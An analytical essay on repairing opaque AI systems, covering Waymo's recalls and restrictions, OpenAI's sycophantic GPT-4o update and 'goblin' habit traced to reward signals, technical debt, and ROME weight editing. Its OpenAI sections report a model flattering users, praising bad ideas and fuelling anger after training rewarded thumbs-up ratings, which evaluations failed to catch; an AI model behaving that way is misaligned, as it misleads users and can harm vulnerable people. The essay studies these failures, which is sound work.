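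The direct cause on 12 January was a human mistake, which readable weights would not have prevented. It is less clear why the software needed help with a bus that had its lights on and its stop arms out. Recognising signals in camera images is a typical task for a trained network, so the reason may have been hard to find. The Texas Tribune reported that Waymo had collected data on the district's buses in December, apparently to improve how its cars recognise and respond to the signals. This resembles Tesla's method of repairing a fault with new examples. Opacity may therefore have mattered more for recognising the bus than for the fault in the recall.

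If so, the November repair may have fixed the fault it was meant for while cars continued to pass buses for other reasons. Waymo's numbers fit this reading. It linked 12 citations to the priority-vehicle feature, all from between 25 September and 14 November, although Austin alone had documented 19 violations by late November. Some of the remaining violations may not have led to a citation, but others may have had a different cause. Confirming that the repair removed one cause would therefore not show that the cars now stop for school buses.

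On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. It is examining whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents, since most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

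"Most" is hard to interpret without the total number of incidents, which NHTSA treats as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo used the faulty release widely for about nine weeks before completing the repair, while the period after the repair lasted about 50 weeks, including the summer holidays. If NHTSA had counted, for example, 40 incidents in the first period and 60 in the second, most would have come after the repair, but the weekly number would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.2. The rate per mile would have fallen further if the fleet was growing.

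The public counts don't settle the matter either. Austin's total rose from 19 violations in late November to 24 by mid-January, so most of its cases came before the repair or during it. Atlanta's schools recorded only six. NHTSA has therefore probably counted many incidents that appear in neither city's total. This also weakens Waymo's point about citations. A police officer or a camera on the bus has to catch a violation before anyone can ticket it, and the first event in Waymo's own history led to no ticket.

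### Restricting the cars instead of repairing them

Waymo responded differently to two other faults in 2026. On 20 April, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but still drove in. The same day, Waymo restricted its service, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. It then filed a recall for 3,791 vehicles, with the restriction as a temporary remedy (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

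Waymo can impose a restriction of this kind quickly because nobody has to find the cause of the fault first. People can also read the restriction, even if they cannot read the driving software. An engineer can write "Do not use this road in heavy rain" as a rule in an afternoon, and an inspector can check it on a map. In effect, Waymo puts ordinary program logic around driving software that it cannot yet trust in one situation.

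But the rule only works if Waymo can predict where the danger will be. A month after the flood restrictions began, Waymo cars encountered floodwater in Atlanta, and one needed recovery, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Waymo then suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of the weather (SFist, 2026). In May, Waymo was still developing a final repair, and NHTSA (2026) told it to file an amended report describing one. It is unclear whether Waymo has since made that repair.

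Waymo may have accepted these restrictions and refused Austin's because of the difference in cost. The Austin school district wanted the cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., which is more than eight hours of every school day and includes both rush hours. This would have removed the risk from Waymo's cars during those hours, but any one car would seldom have met the hazard, and Waymo would have lost most of its workday commuter business.

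### The freeway repair

Waymo's freeway service best shows what happens after a restriction, because Waymo did release a repair. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The next day, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the root causes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the fault to software that ranked other freeway hazards above construction zones "and/or" failed to recognise the zones.

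The first of those causes resembles the school-bus fault, in which the software also prioritised the wrong goal. The second is a failure of recognition. Waymo did not say which cause affected which car. Its engineers may have been unable to tell the two apart, which would be an effect of opacity, or the form may have summarised several different events.

Waymo began to install a repair on 16 June, four weeks after the restriction, and finished by 29 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. Cars began to return to freeways on 25 June. Public rides on freeways resumed on 29 July, ten weeks after the restriction, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways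 again* (2026).

The repair did not prevent further closed-lane incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Among the incidents it cited was one in which a car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

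A repair could pass its tests and still fail like this if the failure is rare. In May, Waymo said that its cars passed construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, they would have made about 400,000 passages in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, with 11 failures, or one in about 36,000. If failures were independent, a trial of 10,000 passages would have about a three-in-four chance of finding none. The 10,000 presumably includes city streets, so the true failure rate on freeways must be higher, but engineers also have far fewer freeway closures to test on.

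The failures were not independent either. All 13 spring incidents happened on three days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same badly marked closure, whereas human drivers vary. The formula for test miles assumes that each mile is an independent trial, so it overstates the evidence about closures in general when a fleet passes the same closure a thousand times.

Waymo filed a new recall for closed lanes on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles, and was still developing the remedy at the end of the month. On the same day it filed another for intersections where police direct traffic by hand, after a collision in which an obstruction briefly hid the officer from the car. Waymo had finished its repair for the second problem on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

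Repair and verification now limit how soon Waymo can resume driverless freeway rides. Waymo has the cars, the customers and the roads, and in California it also had permission until the DMV withdrew it. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* (2026) points out that losing freeway access may mean longer rides, different routes and higher costs compared with Uber or Lyft. Waymo also loses the driverless freeway miles that could have exposed further faults, although it continues to test with specialists behind the wheel.

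Readable logic would probably shorten this wait only a little. It would help engineers understand why a car drove between two cones, but the DMV would still want to see cars handle real closures.

### Fewer injuries and a persistent fault

Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its chief safety officer told The Robot Report that it has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. These are the company's own figures, but some outside evidence is consistent with them. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it added cars. Austin recorded two collisions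 involving self-driving cars in 2024, in a county with 15,872 vehicle crashes. Federal data show more self-driving collisions in the city, but fewer than two dozen.

This record is compatible with all of the school district's complaints. At two million miles a week, the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault amount to about one per 1.2 million miles. None of those events involved a collision, so comparing crash rates would not reveal the fault, even though it could lead a car to hit a child stepping out from behind a bus. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating that case separately from the school-bus violations.

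Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the Austin district's police, told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair, because the 25 tickets since August went to a whole fleet rather than one driver, though every car in that fleet runs much the same software. A successful repair should therefore correct all the cars within days, which ticketing cannot do for human drivers, while an unsuccessful one leaves them all likely to repeat the mistake.

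Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses and still decided to recall the software in 2025. California also wants evidence about specific situations. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV will consider lifting its freeway ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A low average injury rate won't meet that condition, however well Waymo establishes it.

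## Two ChatGPT faults traced to training rewards

OpenAI can replace the model behind its chatbot, ChatGPT, without filing a recall or waiting for a regulator. It has published detailed accounts of two faults that reached users through such replacements. One version of ChatGPT flattered users, and several later versions kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI traced both faults to reward signals, the scores that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. It withdrew the flattering version within days but took months to find the cause of the goblin references.

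### Rewards that added up to flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and praised bad ideas, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

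OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such updates. Engineers take a model already trained on a large amount of data and train it further on examples of ideal responses, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Separate signals can reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe or popular with users, and the engineers decide how much each one counts.

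The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a candid answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and that two changes to the training each add 0.12 to the flattering answer's score. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores 0.08 higher. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher, and training starts to favour it. Engineers who tested each change separately would approve both. If they later removed one change at a time to find the cause, removing either would fix the fault, so each would appear to be the cause. Testing every combination in advance soon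 becomes impractical, since ten optional changes allow 1,024 combinations, each of which would need its own training run.

Engineers can read a list of reward signals, but not the weights that training on those signals produces. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams met on Monday 28 April, reviewed what had gone into the update, and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Opacity therefore did little to delay finding a likely cause. But it left the engineers unable to predict the flattery from the list, and it made their explanation hard to confirm. An obvious test would be to train the same update again without the thumbs signal and compare the two models. OpenAI did not report doing this, and on 2 May it still wrote only that the changes "may have played a part".

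### Why the tests passed the update

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts covering areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm done by malicious users.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The measures included thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used ChatGPT. Users liked the update, but training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings, so a test that counted them was unlikely to reveal that the model was earning them by flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 study by Anthropic, a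 rival AI company, which found that preference models, trained to predict which answers people like, often favour a well-written sycophantic answer over a more accurate one.

The A/B test also helped choose the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. Users preferred the winner, known internally as HH, and came back to it most often. Choosing the most popular candidate favors the same behavior as rewarding popularity during training, so the test probably made flattery more likely to reach the public.

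Experienced OpenAI staff talk to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that these testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release. Outsiders can't resolve this difference without seeing the messages. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the update because it gave more weight to users' reactions than to the testers' doubts.

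A direct test for sycophancy would probably have caught the fault without anyone reading the weights. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, and OpenAI was developing its own. The lack of a test was therefore a larger obstacle than opacity. Similarly, testing against recorded school-bus stops might have helped Waymo avoid its recall.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks. It said that problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (confidently stating things that are false) could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let some users try certain updates early and comment on them, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Under these rules, some later releases would have to wait for verification, which the April 2025 release had hardly done.

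### Four days to withdraw, fifteen weeks to replace

OpenAI watched the early reactions over the weekend and decided by Sunday 27 April that the update was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, a written instruction the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems, and it finished about four days after the rollout.

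The rollback returned hundreds of millions of people to GG, a version from late March, but did not remove all of the flattery. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. But GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains.

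The replacement came with a new model, GPT-5, on 7 August, fifteen weeks after the 25 April rollout. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model less than further training does. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the faster GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

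The fifteen weeks are an overestimate of the repair time, because GPT-5 was a new model with many other improvements, and OpenAI didn't say when the work on sycophancy was ready. The wait still mattered to users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, three of whom died. Nobody can confidently assign these cases to a particular version, and the first worrying emails had reached Altman in March, before the April update.

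It's also hard to tell when a fault like this is gone. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT through its ordinary chat page and found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o, though GPT-5 still showed nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The study also tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's interface for software developers in early October 2025, and found a complete reversal of the behaviour the same benchmark had recorded in mid-August. A developer whose model passes such a test may therefore need to repeat it within weeks. Other companies have the same problem. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured an average sycophancy score of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0 models, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, so Gemini 3.0 mostly reversed a small regression in 2.5. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it compared gave users more supporting than opposing considerations,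 with no significant trend since 2024.

### Following the goblins back to a reward

The second fault was that ChatGPT began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. It told one user that ovens are "filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). OpenAI published its diagnosis on 29 April 2026.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign of the problem to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, so the company looked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming, and the model kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI has not published the starting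 rate, so outsiders can't tell how many more uses the 175% rise represented.

The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) dates the model's main version to 5 March 2026. This time analysts broke the mentions down by the personality that users had chosen for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so responses with Nerdy averaged about 78 times as many mentions as those without it.

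The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the strangeness of the world. That might explain some mentions of goblins, but it didn't explain why they kept increasing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex, its AI coding tool, to compare responses that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. Codex checked how each reward signal had scored responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" and responses without them. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

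Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. But an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful throughout, and the comparison can't show whether the word or the playfulness raised the score. A stricter test would replace only the creature word in each answer and score the answer again. The 76.2% figure also doesn't show how large the advantage was.

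The Nerdy reward also didn't explain a third of the mentions, which came from responses without that personality. OpenAI went back through the training and found that the rate of mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. If the rate in Nerdy responses went from one goblin in 100 answers to three, for instance, the rate in other responses might have gone from one in 10,000 to about three in 10,000. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so a habit that training rewards under one prompt can easily appear under another.

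OpenAI also described a loop that could strengthen the habit:

1. The reward favours playful answers, and some of those answers contain goblins.
2. The model writes more goblins during training.
3. Engineers reuse some of its answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. The next round of training teaches the model to imitate those examples, goblins included.

When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, its next model, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

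This is a good investigation, but it relies on counting words in responses, scores and training data. OpenAI did not report reading the cause from the model's weights, or training a copy without the Nerdy reward to see whether the mentions of goblins disappeared. It wrote that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from the Nerdy training. A second reward that favoured creatures under every prompt could produce the same parallel rise. The data is private, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

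Some independent evidence makes the explanation more plausible. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when one model judged another's output during training, a trait of the judge could pass to the trained model through the scores alone. In two of the setups, a few per cent of the variation in the reward carried the trait, and removing that part stopped the transfer. Rewording a single sentence that described the judge's preference made one of the effects disappear. A small bias in a reward can evidently matter, but its effect may be hard to predict.

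The goblin fault was also unusually easy to trace, because an analyst can search millions of answers for the word "goblin", much as a programmer searches code for "open_vents". Flattery is harder to find this way because no word reliably marks it. "Great question" may be sincere, and agreement is correct when the user is right.

### A written instruction instead of a repair

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. The company also filtered creature words out of its training data and removed the reward that favoured creatures. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

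OpenAI employees had noticed the habit during testing in Codex, so when the company released GPT-5.5 in April, it included an instruction there to "never talk about" goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that OpenAI had posted the instruction on the code-sharing site GitHub, so outsiders could check this part of the story. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction, which allows the habit to return.

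Like Waymo's map restrictions, the instruction is readable and quick to change, but it leaves the behaviour in the weights. It also names only the creatures that someone had found and relies on a general clause for the rest. This is probably a sensible compromise for a harmless habit, since delaying a major model to remove it would be hard to justify. OpenAI didn't say how much training it would have had to repeat to repair GPT-5.5.

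A rollback wouldn't have worked well either. The flattering update arrived suddenly, and a slightly better version was available from a month before. But the goblins had increased gradually over several models, so OpenAI would have had to go back to a version from before November 2025 and lose its improvements since then. A company only has to know that a version is worse than the last one to withdraw it, but to remove a cause, it has to find the cause, change the training, and produce and test a new model.

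Roughly four months passed between the first clear sign of the goblins and the discovery of the Nerdy connection, but OpenAI was not searching the whole time, having decided in November that the problem was minor. If the second investigation began with the release of GPT-5.4 on 5 March, it took at most eight weeks, since OpenAI published the result on 29 April. A company that considered the fault dangerous would presumably have found the cause sooner, but its users would still have had to wait for a new model to get the repair. OpenAI's account contains no figures from a model trained after the repair.

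### "Changing anything changes everything"

Engineers at Google described this kind of problem in 2015, when machine learning was mostly used to rank advertisements or filter spam. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues argued that such systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain. They borrowed the term "technical debt" from software engineering, where it means the extra work that moving fast now creates later. They wrote that machine learning has all the maintenance problems of ordinary code and several of its own.

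Their best-known principle is "Changing Anything Changes Everything", or CACE. Suppose a model uses many inputs to predict whether someone will click on an advertisement. If the typical values of one input change, retraining the model may change the importance of all the others. Adding an input, choosing different training data or altering a setting can have the same effect, so engineers can't improve one part in isolation.

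Sculley and colleagues also warned of feedback loops, in which a model influences the data that will train it later, and noted that gradual loops are harder to detect. The goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data fit this description closely. Their paper also warns about "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its owners keeping track. Something similar may have happened when Nerdy answers ended up as examples for a model that had no Nerdy personality. Sculley and colleagues recommended measuring a model's behaviour separately for different slices of its use, which is how OpenAI found the goblins after an average over all of ChatGPT had made them look unimportant.

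Recent work on sycophancy gives the principle some experimental support. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. The models tended to give in under sustained pressure, but instructing them to prioritise accuracy could make them cold and dismissive. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopt a position when a user endorses it and when a supposedly reliable source does. The two rates rose and fell together, so a fix that makes a model less easily swayed by users may also make it ignore good evidence. After the release of GPT-5, some users complained that ChatGPT had become colder, and by October the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people.

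CACE is too strong if taken literally. GPT-4o could still write code after the April update, and OpenAI had found little wrong with it in offline evaluations. But engineers can't know in advance which behaviours a change will leave unchanged, and they can only test for faults they have thought of.

### Undoing a change in code and in weights

Faults spread in ordinary software too. Sculley and colleagues mention Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code in its system behaved unexpectedly. Software companies also regularly roll back bad releases, often long before they understand what went wrong. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in a chatbot's personality.

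Programmers have better tools than neural network developers for predicting where a change will spread. Sculley and colleagues note that compilers can trace which parts of a program depend on which others, while tools that do this for data are much rarer. OpenAI had no comparable tool to predict that a reward for one personality would affect the rest of ChatGPT.

A second and probably more important difference is that engineers can often undo a single change in ordinary software, but not in a trained model. If one of twenty changes in a software release is faulty, a programmer can often remove it and keep the other nineteen. Version-control tools make this routine, though it isn't always possible because later code may depend on the faulty part. OpenAI's April update combined improvements in several areas with a stronger tendency to flatter, all in one set of weights. Engineers could remove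 the thumbs signal from the training process, but not its effects from the finished model. They had to choose between the whole update and the previous version, which also flattered people.

If the models' logic had been readable, OpenAI might have removed the flattery in April while keeping the rest of the update, and could have removed the goblin references from GPT-5.5 before release. Researchers have tried to make similarly selective repairs by changing a model's weights directly, and others are trying to automate the search for causes. OpenAI reported using neither approach for these two faults, except that it used Codex to help compare the goblin scores.

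## Editing one fact in a language model's weights

Researchers who try to repair a language model by changing selected weights have worked mostly on simple facts, because facts are easier to test than a manner of speaking such as ChatGPT's flattery. For example, if a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", they try to change its weights so that it answers "Paris" and otherwise behaves as before. They choose a false fact so that the model can't have learned it earlier.

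*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a well-known method for editing one fact in a language model's weights. ROME searches for the right layer of the network and uses a formula to change that layer's weights.

### Tracing a fact to a layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Every layer adds two results to this state, one from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a feed-forward block, which processes each token by itself.

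To find out which of these blocks matter for a fact, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which runs the same sentence through the network three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which usually makes "Seattle" much less probable.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one hidden state from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, that state carried information about the answer.

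They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and roughly 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 percentage points. At that token, the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers had about four times the effect of the attention blocks. The researchers concluded that these feed-forward blocks retrieve facts about the Space Needle when the model processes the last token of that name.

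### Writing a new value for a key

ROME treats one weight matrix in a feed-forward block as a store of keys and values. The key is a list of numbers that represents the subject. Multiplying the matrix by the key gives the value, which encodes what the layer has stored about the subject. The block then adds the value to the hidden state.

To get the key for the Space Needle, ROME places the name after 50 short snippets of random text and averages the numbers that reach the matrix. It then searches for a value that makes "Paris" highly probable. A penalty discourages values that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower. Finally, ROME replaces the matrix:

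```
Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ
Λ = (v* − W k*) / ((C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ k*)
```

- *W* is the old matrix and *Ŵ* the edited one.
- *k\** is the key for the Space Needle, and *v\** is the new value, which leads to "Paris".
- *C* equals *KKᵀ*, where the columns of *K* are keys from other text. It records which directions those keys commonly point in. ROME estimates it from a sample of Wikipedia.
- *Λ* is a column of numbers proportional to the gap between the new value and the old one.
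- ᵀ turns a column into a row, and *C*⁻¹ is the inverse of *C*.

The change is "rank-one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. The edited matrix changes the values of the other keys less than any other matrix that returns exactly *v\** for *k\**, as measured by the sum of squared changes.

A small example with invented numbers shows what *C* does. Each value consists of two numbers, the support for Seattle and the support for Paris, and *W* returns every key unchanged. The store holds eight keys equal to (1, 0), for other landmarks in Seattle, and one equal to (0, 1), for the Louvre. *C* is then a diagonal matrix with entries 8 and 1. The Space Needle's key is (2, 1), so the model answers "Seattle". The new value should be (0.5, 2.5).

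```
C⁻¹ k*        = (2/8, 1/1) = (0.25, 1)
(C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ k*  = 0.25 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 1.5
v* − W k*     = (0.5, 2.5) − (2, 1) = (−1.5, 1.5)
Λ             = (−1.5, 1.5) / 1.5 = (−1, 1)

Ŵ = | 1  0 |  +  | −0.25  −1 |  =  | 0.75  −1 |
    | 0  1 |     |  0.25   1 |     | 0.25   2 |
```

The last column of this table shows the result of the same edit when the formula leaves out the other keys by setting both diagonal entries of *C* to 1.

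| Key | Value before | Value after ROME | Value if the edit ignores other keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle (2, 1) | (2, 1), Seattle | (0.5, 2.5), Paris | (0.5, 2.5), Paris |
| Other Seattle landmarks (1, 0) | (1, 0), Seattle | (0.75, 0.25), Seattle | (0.4, 0.6), Paris |
| Louvre (0, 1) | (0, 1), Paris | (−1, 2), Paris | (−0.3, 1.3), Paris |

The careless edit makes the model place every Seattle landmark in Paris. ROME avoids this by putting most of the change in the direction that fewer keys use. But it still changes all four numbers in the matrix and halves Seattle's lead over Paris for the other landmarks. A few more edits of this kind could make the model place them in Paris too.

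Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false facts, one at a time. After the edit, GPT-2 XL assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one in practically every case, and for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, against 78.1% before editing. In the larger model GPT-J, simple fine-tuning, which continues training on the new fact, also inserted every fact, but it left the answers wrong for nearly 90% of similar subjects. By these measures, ROME came close to working like a software patch. Meng and colleagues still presented it as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not for large-scale practical use.

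### The layer that holds a fact and the layer to edit

A programmer who finds the line that causes a fault normally changes that line. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) tested whether causal tracing is as useful for choosing where to edit a language model. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then used ROME to edit each one at several layers. If tracing finds the right place to edit, an edit should work better in a layer where the fact has a strong tracing effect.

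Tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing was hardly more useful when the researchers tried erasing or strengthening facts.

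ROME could change many facts that seemed to be stored in layers it never edits. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the other layers contribute. If so, the edit may hide the old fact without removing it, as if a programmer had left a faulty line in place and corrected its output later in the program. The result also means that knowing where a network stores something may not make it quicker to fix. Hase and colleagues tested only short factual prompts and fairly small models, so this may not hold for every kind of fault. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) chose which layers to edit by analysing gradients, which measure how sensitive a model's error is to each weight. On models of up to 12 billion parameters, this method beat the tracing-based choice by an average of 7.9% after ten successive edits.

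### Facts that should change with the edit

If an edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, it should also change its country to France. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of several thousand edits, with an average of about 20 to 25 questions per edit about related facts, some of which should change and some of which should stay the same. To make the test fair, they counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand.

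ROME and two other methods that change weights averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. On questions that followed logically from the edit, ROME scored 53.8% in GPT-J for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because a popular subject has more facts connected to it. In roughly three quarters of a sample of ROME's failures, the model produced a new wrong answer, unrelated text, or something like "unknown" rather than repeating the old answer.

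*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) finds the same weakness, reporting a gap of up to 24% between edited facts and the facts they entail, for ROME and for fine-tuning. An edit can also fail to carry over when the sentence is reversed. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits.

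### Success when the model writes its own answer

Researchers commonly reported success rates above 95% for editing methods. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that much of this success came from how they tested the methods.

The usual tests relied on teacher forcing. Suppose the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the edited model begins with "Albert". The test counts one mistake, then feeds the model "Wilhelm" as if the model had written it, and checks whether "Conrad" comes next. A model that would have gone on to write about Albert Einstein can get two of the three words right this way. The tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, so they missed later failures, such as a model repeating Röntgen's name over and over or claiming that "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

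Yang and colleagues took questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers one at a time, and let the model write freely until it stopped. Another language model judged the answers. The six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. Rates varied widely, from 1.2% for GRACE to 58.5% for ROME and 61.1% for a form of fine-tuning.

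The stopping rule mattered most. In a separate experiment on Llama-3-8b, ROME scored 95.4% when the test cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, but 47.8% with the same weights when the model ended its own output. The usual test, like OpenAI's A/B test for flattery, measured something close to what the engineers wanted and missed the fault.

### Thousands of edits

A company would have to correct many facts in the same model over months. *More Edits, More Stable*, a 2026 paper on such sequences of edits, formally defines the goals of an edit. These include recalling the new facts, recognising them when they are reworded, and changing unrelated answers as little as possible. Early methods failed at all three fairly quickly.

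Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied up to 1,000 edits in a row with ROME. At first the models slowly lost earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then, between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model lose nearly all the edited facts and fail at every test task. These "disabling edits" moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. An engineer could perhaps catch such an edit by its size before releasing the model, but that would not stop the gradual decline.

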